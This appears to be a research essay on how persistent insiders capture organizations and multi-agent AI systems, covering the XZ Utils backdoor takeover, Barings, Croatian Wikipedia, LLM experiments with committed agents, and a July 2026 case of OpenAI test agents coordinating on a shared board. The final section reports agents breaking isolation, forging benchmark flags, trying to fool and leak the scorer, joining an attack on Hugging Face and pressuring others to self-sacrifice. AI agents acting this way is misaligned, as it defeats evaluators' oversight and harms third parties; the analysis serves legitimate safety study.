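Suppose the accounting program has only one scheduler, and a captor needs 100 hours of persuasion to win it over. The company replaces it with five schedulers, each with one module and a fifth of the old scheduler's time and information. If winning over each one takes 20 hours, a captor that wants Larch everywhere still needs 100 hours, so the division doesn't slow it down. A captor that cares only about invoices needs 20. Stigler's narrow agencies are in the same position as the invoice scheduler.

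If all five schedulers must instead approve every agenda item, and each has as much time and information as the original one, the captor needs 500 hours. Madison had this arrangement in mind. It takes five times the resources to run, and the captor may still need little more than the original 100 hours if the same argument persuades all five schedulers, as it might if they run on one model.

Requiring everyone's approval protects only against a captor that wants something to change. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could use the *liberum veto* to stop a bill and end the session. Russia and Prussia wanted their neighbour to stay weak, and in the eighteenth century they repeatedly paid deputies to use it. One deputy was enough to prevent reform, so they didn't need to control the king or a majority. Five vetoes would make it hard to move the accounting program onto Larch,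 but if the program already ran on Larch, a single scheduler with a veto could keep it there.

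## How single insiders gained control of organizations

Requiring five schedulers to agree protects the accounting program only if five different agents hold those posts. An insider who gradually takes over several posts has fewer colleagues to persuade. Single insiders have done this in a volunteer software project and a London bank, although the one at the bank may not have steered anything. A small group did it at an online encyclopedia.

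The incoherence in these cases is mostly division between rival departments or rival editors. Noise contributes little to it, and cycling contributes nothing. The software project had hardly any division either, because one overworked volunteer ran it almost alone.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, uses mainly public emails and the record of code changes to reconstruct how an attacker gained control of the project.

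On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, followed by others that still look harmless in retrospect. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's changes. A "Dennis Ens" soon joined in. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and Ens sympathized and suggested that Collin hand part of the project to somebody else. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so somebody probably invented these people to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

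At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 November 2022, 13 months after the first change, the project's documentation named both of them as maintainers. Tan could now add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) noted. Tan then took over more of the project in steps that looked like ordinary help with maintenance. In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time and redirected reports from Google's automated bug-testing service to Tan's own address. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to pages that Tan controlled.

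On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first harmless change, Tan added a backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. Tan then pressed Linux distributors to adopt the new version, with help from more supporters who had no history online. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, discovered the backdoor 34 days after Tan added it. By then it had reached pre-release versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. Tan may have been one person or a team.

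If the goal swap replaced Jia Tan with an equally skilled volunteer who only wanted better compression, the project would have looked much the same for more than two years, with the same bug fixes and probably the same promotion. The two versions would have diverged clearly only in the last five weeks. Tan did capture the project's releases, since their contents came to serve Tan's goal, but a swap experiment that ended in January 2024 would not have detected this. Such an experiment has to run until the component has something to gain by acting on its goal. Whether Tan's control was lasting is debatable. Tan had been publishing the releases for almost a year before misusing them, but Collin still had enough access to take back the website's address afterwards.

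The case supports Christiano's premise that performing well is a good way to gain influence. If the company behind the accounting program gave release rights to any agent whose first 500 changes passed review, an agent that wanted Larch and could wait would earn them as easily as any other. But Tan was presumably a human with a plan, so the case doesn't show how often training would produce such an agent.

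### Barings

Nick Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a small subsidiary of a London bank more than 230 years old. His official job was to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, and his managers considered this trading low-risk. For about two and a half years he also bet on Japanese share and bond prices without permission and hid the losses in secret accounts.

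The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated and published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. Leeson could hide the losses because he controlled both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, according to a summary of the findings in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The inquiry blamed "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind", as quoted in The Independent.

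Other people had a lot of information about Leeson's trading. Managers acknowledged at one point that his supposedly low-risk trading earned over 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business. In the second half of 1994, internal auditors warned that he could override the controls because he ran both offices. The Independent reported that a committee in London told him to reduce his positions but never made sure he did. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes how another Barings company received daily details of the deposits the exchange demanded on all the Singapore trades. The Independent also reported that in January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to a regional manager and the outside auditors found a $75 million shortfall.

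Barings had the kind of information that Christiano thinks suppression requires, but no one combined it. Its London office had data on the main secret account but never analysed them, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1995), the record of parliamentary debates. Leeson reported to several managers, and none of them accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994.

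Internal divisions made this worse. Tony Shale wrote in *Euromoney* that a long feud between the merchant bank and the newer securities business let the Asian derivatives operations grow without proper supervision. The Reserve Bank of Australia adds that the two businesses' very different management styles slowed attempts to build common controls.

Barings might have survived if the hidden losses had been discovered at the end of 1994, when they were a little over £200 million and the group had recorded capital of about £350 million. Two months later the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions added another £100 million. The bank collapsed on 26 February 1995, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1. Leeson received a prison sentence of six and a half years.

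The goal swap is hard to apply to Leeson because nobody established what his goal was. Hansard records that the inquiry could not determine his motives, and The Herald reported that the governor of the Bank of England saw no evidence that he benefited personally. If he wanted to make money for Barings or win back his losses before anyone noticed, the collapse did not serve that goal. He did control the flow of money from London, and just before the collapse, Barings had sent his subsidiary twice the group's capital. But market movements determined what became of that money, so the bank's fate depended on Leeson's actions without reflecting his goal. His case is a disruption that he hid for a long time, and only a small part of it resembles capture.

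He may not have been very persistent either. He could have kept the secret for two and a half years by following one long plan, or by repeatedly covering up his latest loss. An agent in the accounting program could get into the same position without any ambition. If it hid one mistake from the reviewers and kept a note about it, it would start its next task with something to hide.

### Croatian Wikipedia

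Each language edition of Wikipedia largely governs itself. Its administrators can block editors, its "bureaucrats" appoint administrators, and its "checkusers" can see technical data that may show one person running several accounts. On the Croatian edition, a small group came to control all these posts.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes how a group of administrators took control of Croatian Wikipedia, based mainly on 15 interviews with Wikipedia editors and staff. The founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a while, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat. Another, who had built a personality cult according to an interviewee, filled posts with friends, including two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated evidence. The group settled its positions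 in private chats, then presented them to everyone else as agreed. It blocked critics freely because Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on when administrators could block people, and it used fake accounts to rig elections.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, commissioned an assessment from an outside expert and published it in June 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's finding that the group had de facto control of the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020 and seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Under the group's control, the edition's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist government ran during the Second World War, described it from 2017 to 2020 as a "collection and labor camp", while the English,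 German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) dates the first complaints from editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. But the complaints were about the same people who had the power to act on them within the edition. Volunteers from across Wikipedia's editions banned the leading administrator only in November 2020. The assessment described the lack of a working procedure above the individual edition as a significant weakness.

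There is some indirect evidence about what would have happened that decade under administrators with different politics. Other editions covered the same history differently on the same software, and Croatian editors began rewriting the articles once the group had lost power. This suggests that the group's goal shaped the content. It is less clear that any one member's goal did, because the group may have resembled the seven approvers who agreed to back Larch. But one editor said that the leading administrator had an "army" of fake accounts, so part of the apparent group may have been one person.

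### Several posts in the same hands

| | XZ Utils | Barings | Croatian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Almost 28 months of useful work before the attack | About two and a half years of hidden trading, perhaps without a long-term plan | About ten years of control |
| Combined roles | Wrote, approved and released code | Made the trades and controlled their records | Wrote articles, blocked critics, appointed administrators and investigated fake accounts |
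| Source of trust | Real improvements to the code | Large reported profits that were partly false | Mostly friendship and shared politics |
| Responsibility for the whole | One unpaid, overstretched volunteer | Several managers, none of whom accepted it | The group itself, with little effective oversight from outside |

Combined roles are the only feature that all three cases clearly share. This fits Drexler's advice to separate proposing, approving and checking. A second person approving releases would have hindered the insider at XZ, as would an independent office settling trades at Barings. On Croatian Wikipedia the roles were formally separate, but this achieved little because friends filled them. The accounting program would have the same problem if a scheduler could choose its own reviewers.

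Useful work is a less reliable warning sign. Tan could not have succeeded without it, but honest volunteers also become maintainers this way. Putting somebody in charge of the whole project is not enough either. Collin was clearly responsible for XZ Utils, but he had too little time to check everything that Tan, his only regular helper, did, and the fake complainers exploited this.

### The Serbian edition

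The most useful comparison is with Serbian Wikipedia, which seems to have avoided capture. It started in the same month as the Croatian edition, runs on the same software and has about as many readers. Nationalists had similar reasons to want control of it. Kharazian and colleagues attribute its better record to two differences in how it governed itself.

Promotion was open to newcomers on the Serbian edition of Wikipedia. One of its founders recalled that anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two could become a bureaucrat. The edition also had formal rules, including a procedure for removing administrators. Only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits could vote in administrator elections, which made fake accounts less useful. A local charity that promoted Wikipedia also brought outside attention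 to the edition.

Open promotion may protect a project from capture if many newcomers gain power, even though the danger in XZ Utils was a patient newcomer. Suppose, for illustration, that each newcomer has a 2% chance of being a would-be captor. A project that promotes one newcomer to work beside its only maintainer has a 2% chance of giving a captor half the posts. A project that promotes 50 has a 64% chance of letting in at least one captor, but a lone captor would hold only one post in 50, and the others could vote to remove it. Open promotion therefore makes infiltration more likely but control less likely, as long as the project has a working way to remove people. A captor who could bring in many fake accounts would make this calculation wrong, which is one reason for the rules on voting.

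Division also seems to have helped the Serbian edition. One editor remembered its members as split about 50-50 between liberals and right-wingers, and another said that no clan ever had the upper hand. The rival editors worked on the same articles, so each side had a reason to check what the other wrote. Division hurt Barings, where rival departments fought over who controlled which business and none took responsibility for Leeson's work. In the accounting program, 12 reviewers who care about speed and 13 who care about security would protect the program better if both groups reviewed every change than if each group reviewed only its own half.

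This comparison has weaknesses. The Serbian edition averaged 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 on the Croatian one, so it had more people to resist a takeover, though the Croatian group had driven some editors away. Most interviewees saw the takeover as a threat, and the two former Croatian administrators whom the researchers contacted did not reply.

The Serbian edition may also have resisted capture less well than it seemed to. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that on 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias, but the Foundation gave no public reasons for the bans. An experienced editor told Bluerasberry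 and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection to one another and included both supporters and opponents of the government. If so, the edition may have had biased articles without having been captured. If the six turn out to have worked together, open promotion and formal rules would seem to protect much less against capture.

### The cases nobody hears about

XZ Utils, Barings and Croatian Wikipedia are well known because an insider did a lot of harm and was found out. These cases can show how an insider gains control, but not how often this happens or which features of an organization make it more likely. If 90% of organizations let one person combine roles that should be separate, and this had no effect on capture, three captured organizations picked at random would still all have combined roles about 73% of the time. To show that separating roles helps, researchers would also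 need to know how many organizations combine them without being captured. The well-known cases also leave out insiders who were never caught, and those may be the most skilful.

By a rough count, capture has been reported or suspected in six of Wikipedia's more than 300 editions, or about 2%, over roughly two decades. Besides the Croatian case, Kharazian and colleagues mention complaints of similar misrule on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, and the Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition in 2021 over fears of infiltration. Some of the complaints may be wrong, and some small editions could have been captured without anyone reporting it. Kharazian and colleagues also cite a finding that most large projects of this kind become more oligarchic as they grow, so concentrated power seems to be much more common than known capture.

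Failed attempts would be especially informative. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions that two open-source organizations, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned soon after the XZ backdoor was discovered that people had tried similar takeovers of JavaScript projects. Comparing projects that refused such a newcomer with projects that accepted one would show whether a second maintainer, a rule on promotions or simple suspicion stopped the takeover.

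## Whether language-model agents follow one that never changes its mind

Researchers can rerun a population of language-model agents hundreds of times with different newcomers, which they can't do with the history of XZ Utils. Several teams have added committed agents to such populations, with widely differing results. In some experiments a handful of committed agents convert everyone else, while in others committed agents making up a tenth of the population barely influence the rest.

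Most of these populations are more coherent than the accounting program. The agents are usually copies of one model, and in the experiments on overturning a convention, the other agents all agree at the start. The remaining incoherence is mainly noise, because the models choose partly at random and meet in a random order. None of the experiments tests cycling.

### Agreeing on a name

Many of the experiments use the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to say the same word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a program picked two agents at random and asked each for a letter. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed the rules and its last five encounters, but left out that the agent belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single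 letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

The researchers then took populations that had agreed on one of two letters and added committed agents that always gave the other. The critical mass of committed agents needed to switch the rest ranged from 2% of the population with Llama-3-70B to 67% with the older Llama-2-70B. Below it, populations ended up mixed, with the committed agents still using their own letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their letter without any committed agents.

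People fall between these extremes. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had 194 people in ten groups play a similar game online. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) puts the resulting critical mass at about 25%.

The critical mass also depended on the letter. Agents with no history showed no preference between the two letters, but by their third encounter they leaned towards one of them. After one sequence of encounters, for example, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Because of differences like this, populations usually settled on one "strong" letter, and it took more committed agents to overturn it.

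The strong word wins more reliably in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to study this with little computation. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to say each word after each of them, then ran simulations that looked up these probabilities. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations chose the strong word in 63% of runs when they were small and in every run when they were large. The group size at which chance stopped affecting the outcome varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

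That study had no committed agents, but it suggests that a captor can succeed by luck in a small group, while a large group's own leaning matters more. If Larch is the strong option, the accounting program may settle on it whatever the scheduler does.

### Easy to change, hard to change back

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) took every pair among eight words for emotions and measured, in both directions, the critical mass of committed agents needed to switch a population from one word to the other. With a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but changing it back took more than 63%. For a different pair, the population switched one way without any committed agents, and no number of them could make it switch back.

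Suppose 10% of the agents in the first example are committed, and the population starts on the word that is easy to replace. The population adopts the other word if the committed agents promote it, and keeps the original if they support that. An early change of their goal therefore changes the outcome, which can look like control. A late swap fails, because restoring the first word after the population has adopted the second would require more than 63% of the agents to be committed. The committed agents therefore lack the lasting control that capture requires.

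A committed group can sometimes succeed with fewer members by taking an indirect route. In one simulation based on a Qwen model, promoting the target word directly needed a committed group of 17% of the population. A group of 14% succeeded by first promoting a third word, which weakened the established one, and then switching to the target. The population returned to the original word if the group switched too early, and got stuck on the third if it switched too late. This indirect route was available in fewer than one in five transitions.

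This resembles agenda control. Making a third word available could also raise or lower the critical mass, even if no one promoted it. A scheduler could therefore help Larch by adding another database to the list of options, without arguing for it.

### Position in the network

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated 10,000 agents in networks where most had only a few partners. The simulations reused recorded choices of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

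In the most uneven network, the median critical mass was about 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions, and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. The difference seems to come almost entirely from how often the committed agents talk. The best-connected agents have about 55 partners on average, compared with fewer than nine for the whole population. Each conversation has two places, and at the critical mass the committed agents fill about 16% of all places in each of the three cases. The match is rough because the medians combine four models and eleven pairs of words, but it suggests that the committed agents' share of places in conversations matters more than their share of the population.

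This makes a composite that sends everything through a few schedulers vulnerable. A scheduler that makes up 1% of the agents but takes part in a sixth of the conversations could have the influence of a much larger group. Very active committed agents had a similar advantage in Mistry and colleagues' classical model.

The model and the direction of change still matter a great deal. These are the medians for committed agents in random positions:

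| Model | To overturn the strong word, everyone connected | To overturn the weak word, everyone connected | To overturn the strong word, four partners each | To overturn the weak word, four partners each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

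Limiting each agent to four partners made GPT-4o and Phi-4 populations easier to convert but made strong words in Llama populations harder to displace. Some conditions were far from these medians. In 27 of the conditions tested, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population to convert it, and in 15 the established word collapsed without any committed agents.

### When agents see only what others think

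A minority can also shift agents on subjects where the model has a preference, unlike the arbitrary words in a naming game. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political. At each step they showed one agent a list of all the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory and could not see its own previous opinion.

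Let *m* be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The chance that an agent chooses A was close to

½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *β* is the tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own bias towards A. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60% of the time, but if 90% of the group supports B, it chooses A only about 6% of the time. The group can then stay on B indefinitely, although each of its members slightly prefers A.

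De Marzo and colleagues derive the critical number of committed agents from the same formula. With these values, it takes 15 of them to move a group of 50 ordinary agents from A to B, and only six to move it back. In either case the group keeps its new opinion after the committed agents leave.

In the experiments, 35 committed agents changed the majority view in a group of 50 Gemma 3 agents on whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, and the change lasted after the researchers removed the committed agents. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, because the models' bias was strong enough to bring the group back to its earlier view.

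These agents are an extreme form of bounded component, since each carries nothing over from its last turn. That did not protect them from the agent that never changed its mind, because each new prompt gave them only other agents' opinions to base their own on.

### A tenth of the agents, and little movement

The clearest contrary result comes from *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026). Dhayalkar asked eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters how likely various factual claims were, after showing each model a record of its previous answer and then another agent's estimate. He used 73,080 such measurements to fit rules for how the models changed their answers, then used the rules to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds.

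Some of the simulated agents never moved from a probability of 95%. Raising their share from zero to 10% moved the population's average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other agents had moved halfway towards whichever agent they heard from each round, they would have closed nearly 80% of the gap to 95%. Instead, the models tended to drift up or down on their own, depending on the claim, and sometimes moved away from the agent they had just heard.

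The committed agents did appear to destroy consensus. The share of runs that ended in agreement fell from 91% to 17% with one Qwen model and from 100% to zero with Llama 3.1. But Dhayalkar counted a run as agreement only if the standard deviation of the final estimates was below 0.12. If a share *p* of the population is committed to 0.95 and all the others agree on *x*, the standard deviation is

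√(*p*(1 − *p*)) × |0.95 − *x*|

With *p* at 10%, this exceeds 0.12 whenever *x* is below 0.55. If the measure includes the committed agents, as it seems to, a run could fail the test even if every ordinary agent agreed perfectly. The small effect on the average is therefore more convincing evidence than the loss of consensus.

Other studies connect stubbornness with disruption. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that games with more stubborn moves were less likely to end in agreement. The correlation was −0.44, though agents may also have been more stubborn in games that were already going badly. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a hidden insider made small groups less likely to agree.

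Passaro and colleagues studied a different question from Dhayalkar, whose title seems to contradict them. Dhayalkar compared networks that were more or less connected overall and found that connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where opinions ended up. Passaro and colleagues compared committed agents in good and bad positions within the same network. A scheduler may gain a lot from a central position even if the network's general layout hardly matters.

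### One extremist or ten

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In one scenario, 104 agents faced a financial crisis and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to take actions such as withdrawing their savings. The extremists had instructions to give the most alarmed answers every time and to recruit others. The ordinary agents' ratings rose by an average of 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten.

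The experiment cannot show that the extremist caused the shift, because there was no run in which 104 ordinary agents discussed the crisis among themselves. The baseline was a survey taken before the agents had interacted. The agents also kept diaries and reread them each round, so several rounds of thinking about a banking collapse might have alarmed them anyway. If most of the shift had another cause, that could explain why it was the same size with one extremist as with ten. But one extremist may also have been enough, since the simulation spread its message from agent to agent.

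In an election scenario with five extremists, agents' opinions moved about 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but only 0.90 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. There was almost no difference between the models after the first round. Claude's agents had moved 2.53 points by then, but they largely moved back afterwards.

For the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, Chen and colleagues also ran trials without extremists. Adding extremists that always defected lowered GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0%. If there were five extremists, as in most of the experiments, their own defections account for more than a third of that fall, and the ordinary agents cooperated about 87% of the time. In the examples the paper prints, the ordinary agents usually tried cooperating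 with an extremist and then defected to protect themselves. They acted like the extremist without adopting its view, and everyone earned less, so this is closer to disruption than to capture.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what an agent has to go on besides other agents' opinions:

| Study | What the agents decide | What an ordinary agent can refer to | Measure of influence |
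|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | Which of two letters to say | Its last five encounters | Whether everyone switches |
| Passaro and colleagues | Which of two words to say | Its last five encounters | Share needed to convert the population in half of runs |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Which of two opinions to support | A list of the others' opinions | Whether the majority changes |
| Dhayalkar | How likely a claim is to be true | Its previous answer and its knowledge | Change in the average estimate |
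| Chen and colleagues | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Its persona and diary | Change since the first survey |

In a naming game an agent can only follow the others, whereas an agent estimating the truth of a claim can rely on its own knowledge, which limits how far the others can sway it. This difference would explain much of the gap between the naming games and Dhayalkar's result. Choosing a database falls between the two, because agents can test Larch but also benefit from using the same database as the rest of the program.

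The length of the experiment also matters. Dhayalkar's populations ran for 30 rounds, while Passaro and colleagues allowed up to 100,000. A slow effect could look negligible after 30 rounds and complete after 100,000.

Some results also depend on how the researchers built the agents. Akbar and colleagues updated their agents' beliefs with a mathematical formula, which they proved can't produce a tipping point. When they then raised the share of committed agents from 5% to 40%, the majority's opinion rose smoothly, with no tipping point.

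In their runs without committed agents, the average opinion started at 0.50, and classical averaging would have kept it there. It stayed at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 but fell to 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout, because these two models misread other agents' messages in a consistent direction and the errors accumulated. An observer might have mistaken this drift for capture of the group.

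Language models also differ in how closely they follow the classical averaging models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 did so closely, while Mistral Large did not. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistently biased minority moved neutral Llama 3.2 agents further and faster than the classical model with anchoring predicted. The neutral agents also began to justify their views in the minority's language, so the group sounded more united than it was. A critical mass measured with one model and one pair of options is therefore a poor guide to a different composite.

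### Influence without stubbornness

An agent can lead a group even if it is willing to change its mind. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game with eight agents from each of three models in the same family. Each model's agents began with memories full of a meaningless label that only they shared, making this one of the few experiments to start with a divided group. In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, although its agents also took up other labels along the way.

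When a group contained only two models, with 12 agents of each, the larger model's label won 67% of games for GPT-5, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the researchers mixed models of about the same size from different families, the three labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, which is close to chance.

Stronger models may win because they are more consistent. Suppose an agent has heard one label 12 times out of 20. A noisy agent says that label 60% of the time, while a more consistent agent says it more often, giving the others a clearer signal. Even a small advantage can be enough to win most games. In the Gemma 4 family, the largest model's estimated pull was only 8% stronger than the next one's, yet its label won 78% of games.

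This is fairly direct evidence that a consistent part benefits from noise in the others. It also supports Demski and Garrabrant's warning about designs that rely on their parts being equally capable, since the more capable parts could gain influence without seeking it.

### From a fixed opinion to a goal

None of these experiments tested capture. A committed agent repeats the same word whether or not doing so works, while a persistent component pursues a result and may need to change what it says to achieve it. The closest case was the committed group in *Indirect tipping* that began by promoting a third word, but the researchers chose its strategy and when to switch. An agent with a goal would have to work out both for itself. It could also do things that no agent in a naming game can, such as rewriting a shared file or keeping an opponent off a review.

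Some experiments do give agents aims. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for games about shared resources. When simulated users copied the strategies that had earned others the most, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups. They spread because they earned more, not because any single agent promoted them.

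A real test would put about 50 agents to work on a shared program for a few hundred rounds and compare three versions. In the first, no agent favours a particular database for the program. In the second, one agent ends every message by recommending Larch. In the third, that agent has the goal of moving the program to Larch, a file for its notes, and freedom to choose its tactics. The test would then repeat the second and third versions with Alder in place of Larch. If the agent with a goal gets its way much more often than the one that only repeats itself, whichever database it favours, then pursuing a goal gives an agent more influence than repetition alone.

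They should also swap the goal halfway through some runs to check whether the control lasts. The version without a goal would show whether the agents drift towards one database on their own, the comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' opinion scenarios. To find out whether incoherence helps the captor, they would have to vary one kind of incoherence at a time. They could add noise by making the other agents' choices more random, and create division by giving the reviewers conflicting priorities. Restating the original specification at the start of every task would test anchoring.

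Such an experiment would be expensive. Telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes roughly 90 runs of each version. With 50 agents and 200 rounds per run, each version would need about 900,000 agent turns. The expense may be one reason researchers have mostly studied agents choosing between two words.

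## A coordinator among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a shared message board. Many of them worked together for days, though no one had planned it, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent, PHASEONE[big], assigned hundreds of jobs. It may have captured the group, or it may only have organized agents that already had the same goal.

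Most of the evidence comes from the AI evaluation organization METR and from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

The incoherence in this case was mainly noise. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and mixed up names, but they seldom had different goals. Some division arose because each agent had its own task to pass. Neither report describes any cycling.

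### How the board began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and gave some of them large enough budgets to run for days.

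On the evening of July 8, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 doesn't seem to have realized that it had started the exchange. It thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, which was partly true, since others had set up a less popular message board about five hours earlier. OpenAI traces improvised boards back to May.

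Within hours the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag in an unintended way. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". OpenAI ran no such check, but most of the board's work over the next few days went into trying to fool it.

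### A successor with a larger budget

PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI had redacted part of the name, and the investigators put "[big]" in its place) arrived about ten hours after the founder's first message. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects, and warned that the scorer was strict.

Like a bounded component, each of these agents had one task and a limited budget, but the file let the project continue after the agent that started it had used up its budget. Redwood Research had suggested that long-term goals might spread between agents in this way. Here, the file passed on methods and a mistaken belief, but the goal came from the task OpenAI had given both agents.

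PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on July 9 to around 5% by July 11. If a few hundred agents had delegated equally, each would have sent less than 1%. Agents often passed parts of their work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

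With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Nor does the figure show that its assignments counted for more than other agents' did. If an agent receives four assignments, and each has a 10% chance of coming from PHASEONE[big], the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

so 9 in 30 is roughly what its share of the assignments would produce anyway.

One of its projects is better evidence of influence. Agent 49903 had suggested that agents about to finish leave behind a "trip-wire", a script that would tell the board, after they had stopped, how the scorer worked. Several agents tried this on July 9, but agents then mostly dropped the idea. PHASEONE[big] revived it and put three agents in charge of it in turn. On July 11 one of their recruits sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agents might never have returned to trip-wires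 without PHASEONE[big], so it had some control over the agenda.

The coordinator had less success with the resets that sometimes restored an agent's container to an earlier state. It put one agent in charge of finding out how to trigger or predict them, but that agent made little progress. A different agent built the monitoring system that finally worked.

### Recruiters

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. In many cases PHASEONE[big] appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

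Agents on the board could be insistent. One told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The agent EARLY[big] worried about wasting its very large remaining budget. Others urged it on, and it concluded that its prospects were already close to nothing: "Sacrifice rational." KAM1196A promised to run an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. KAM1196A seems to have given in, though the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

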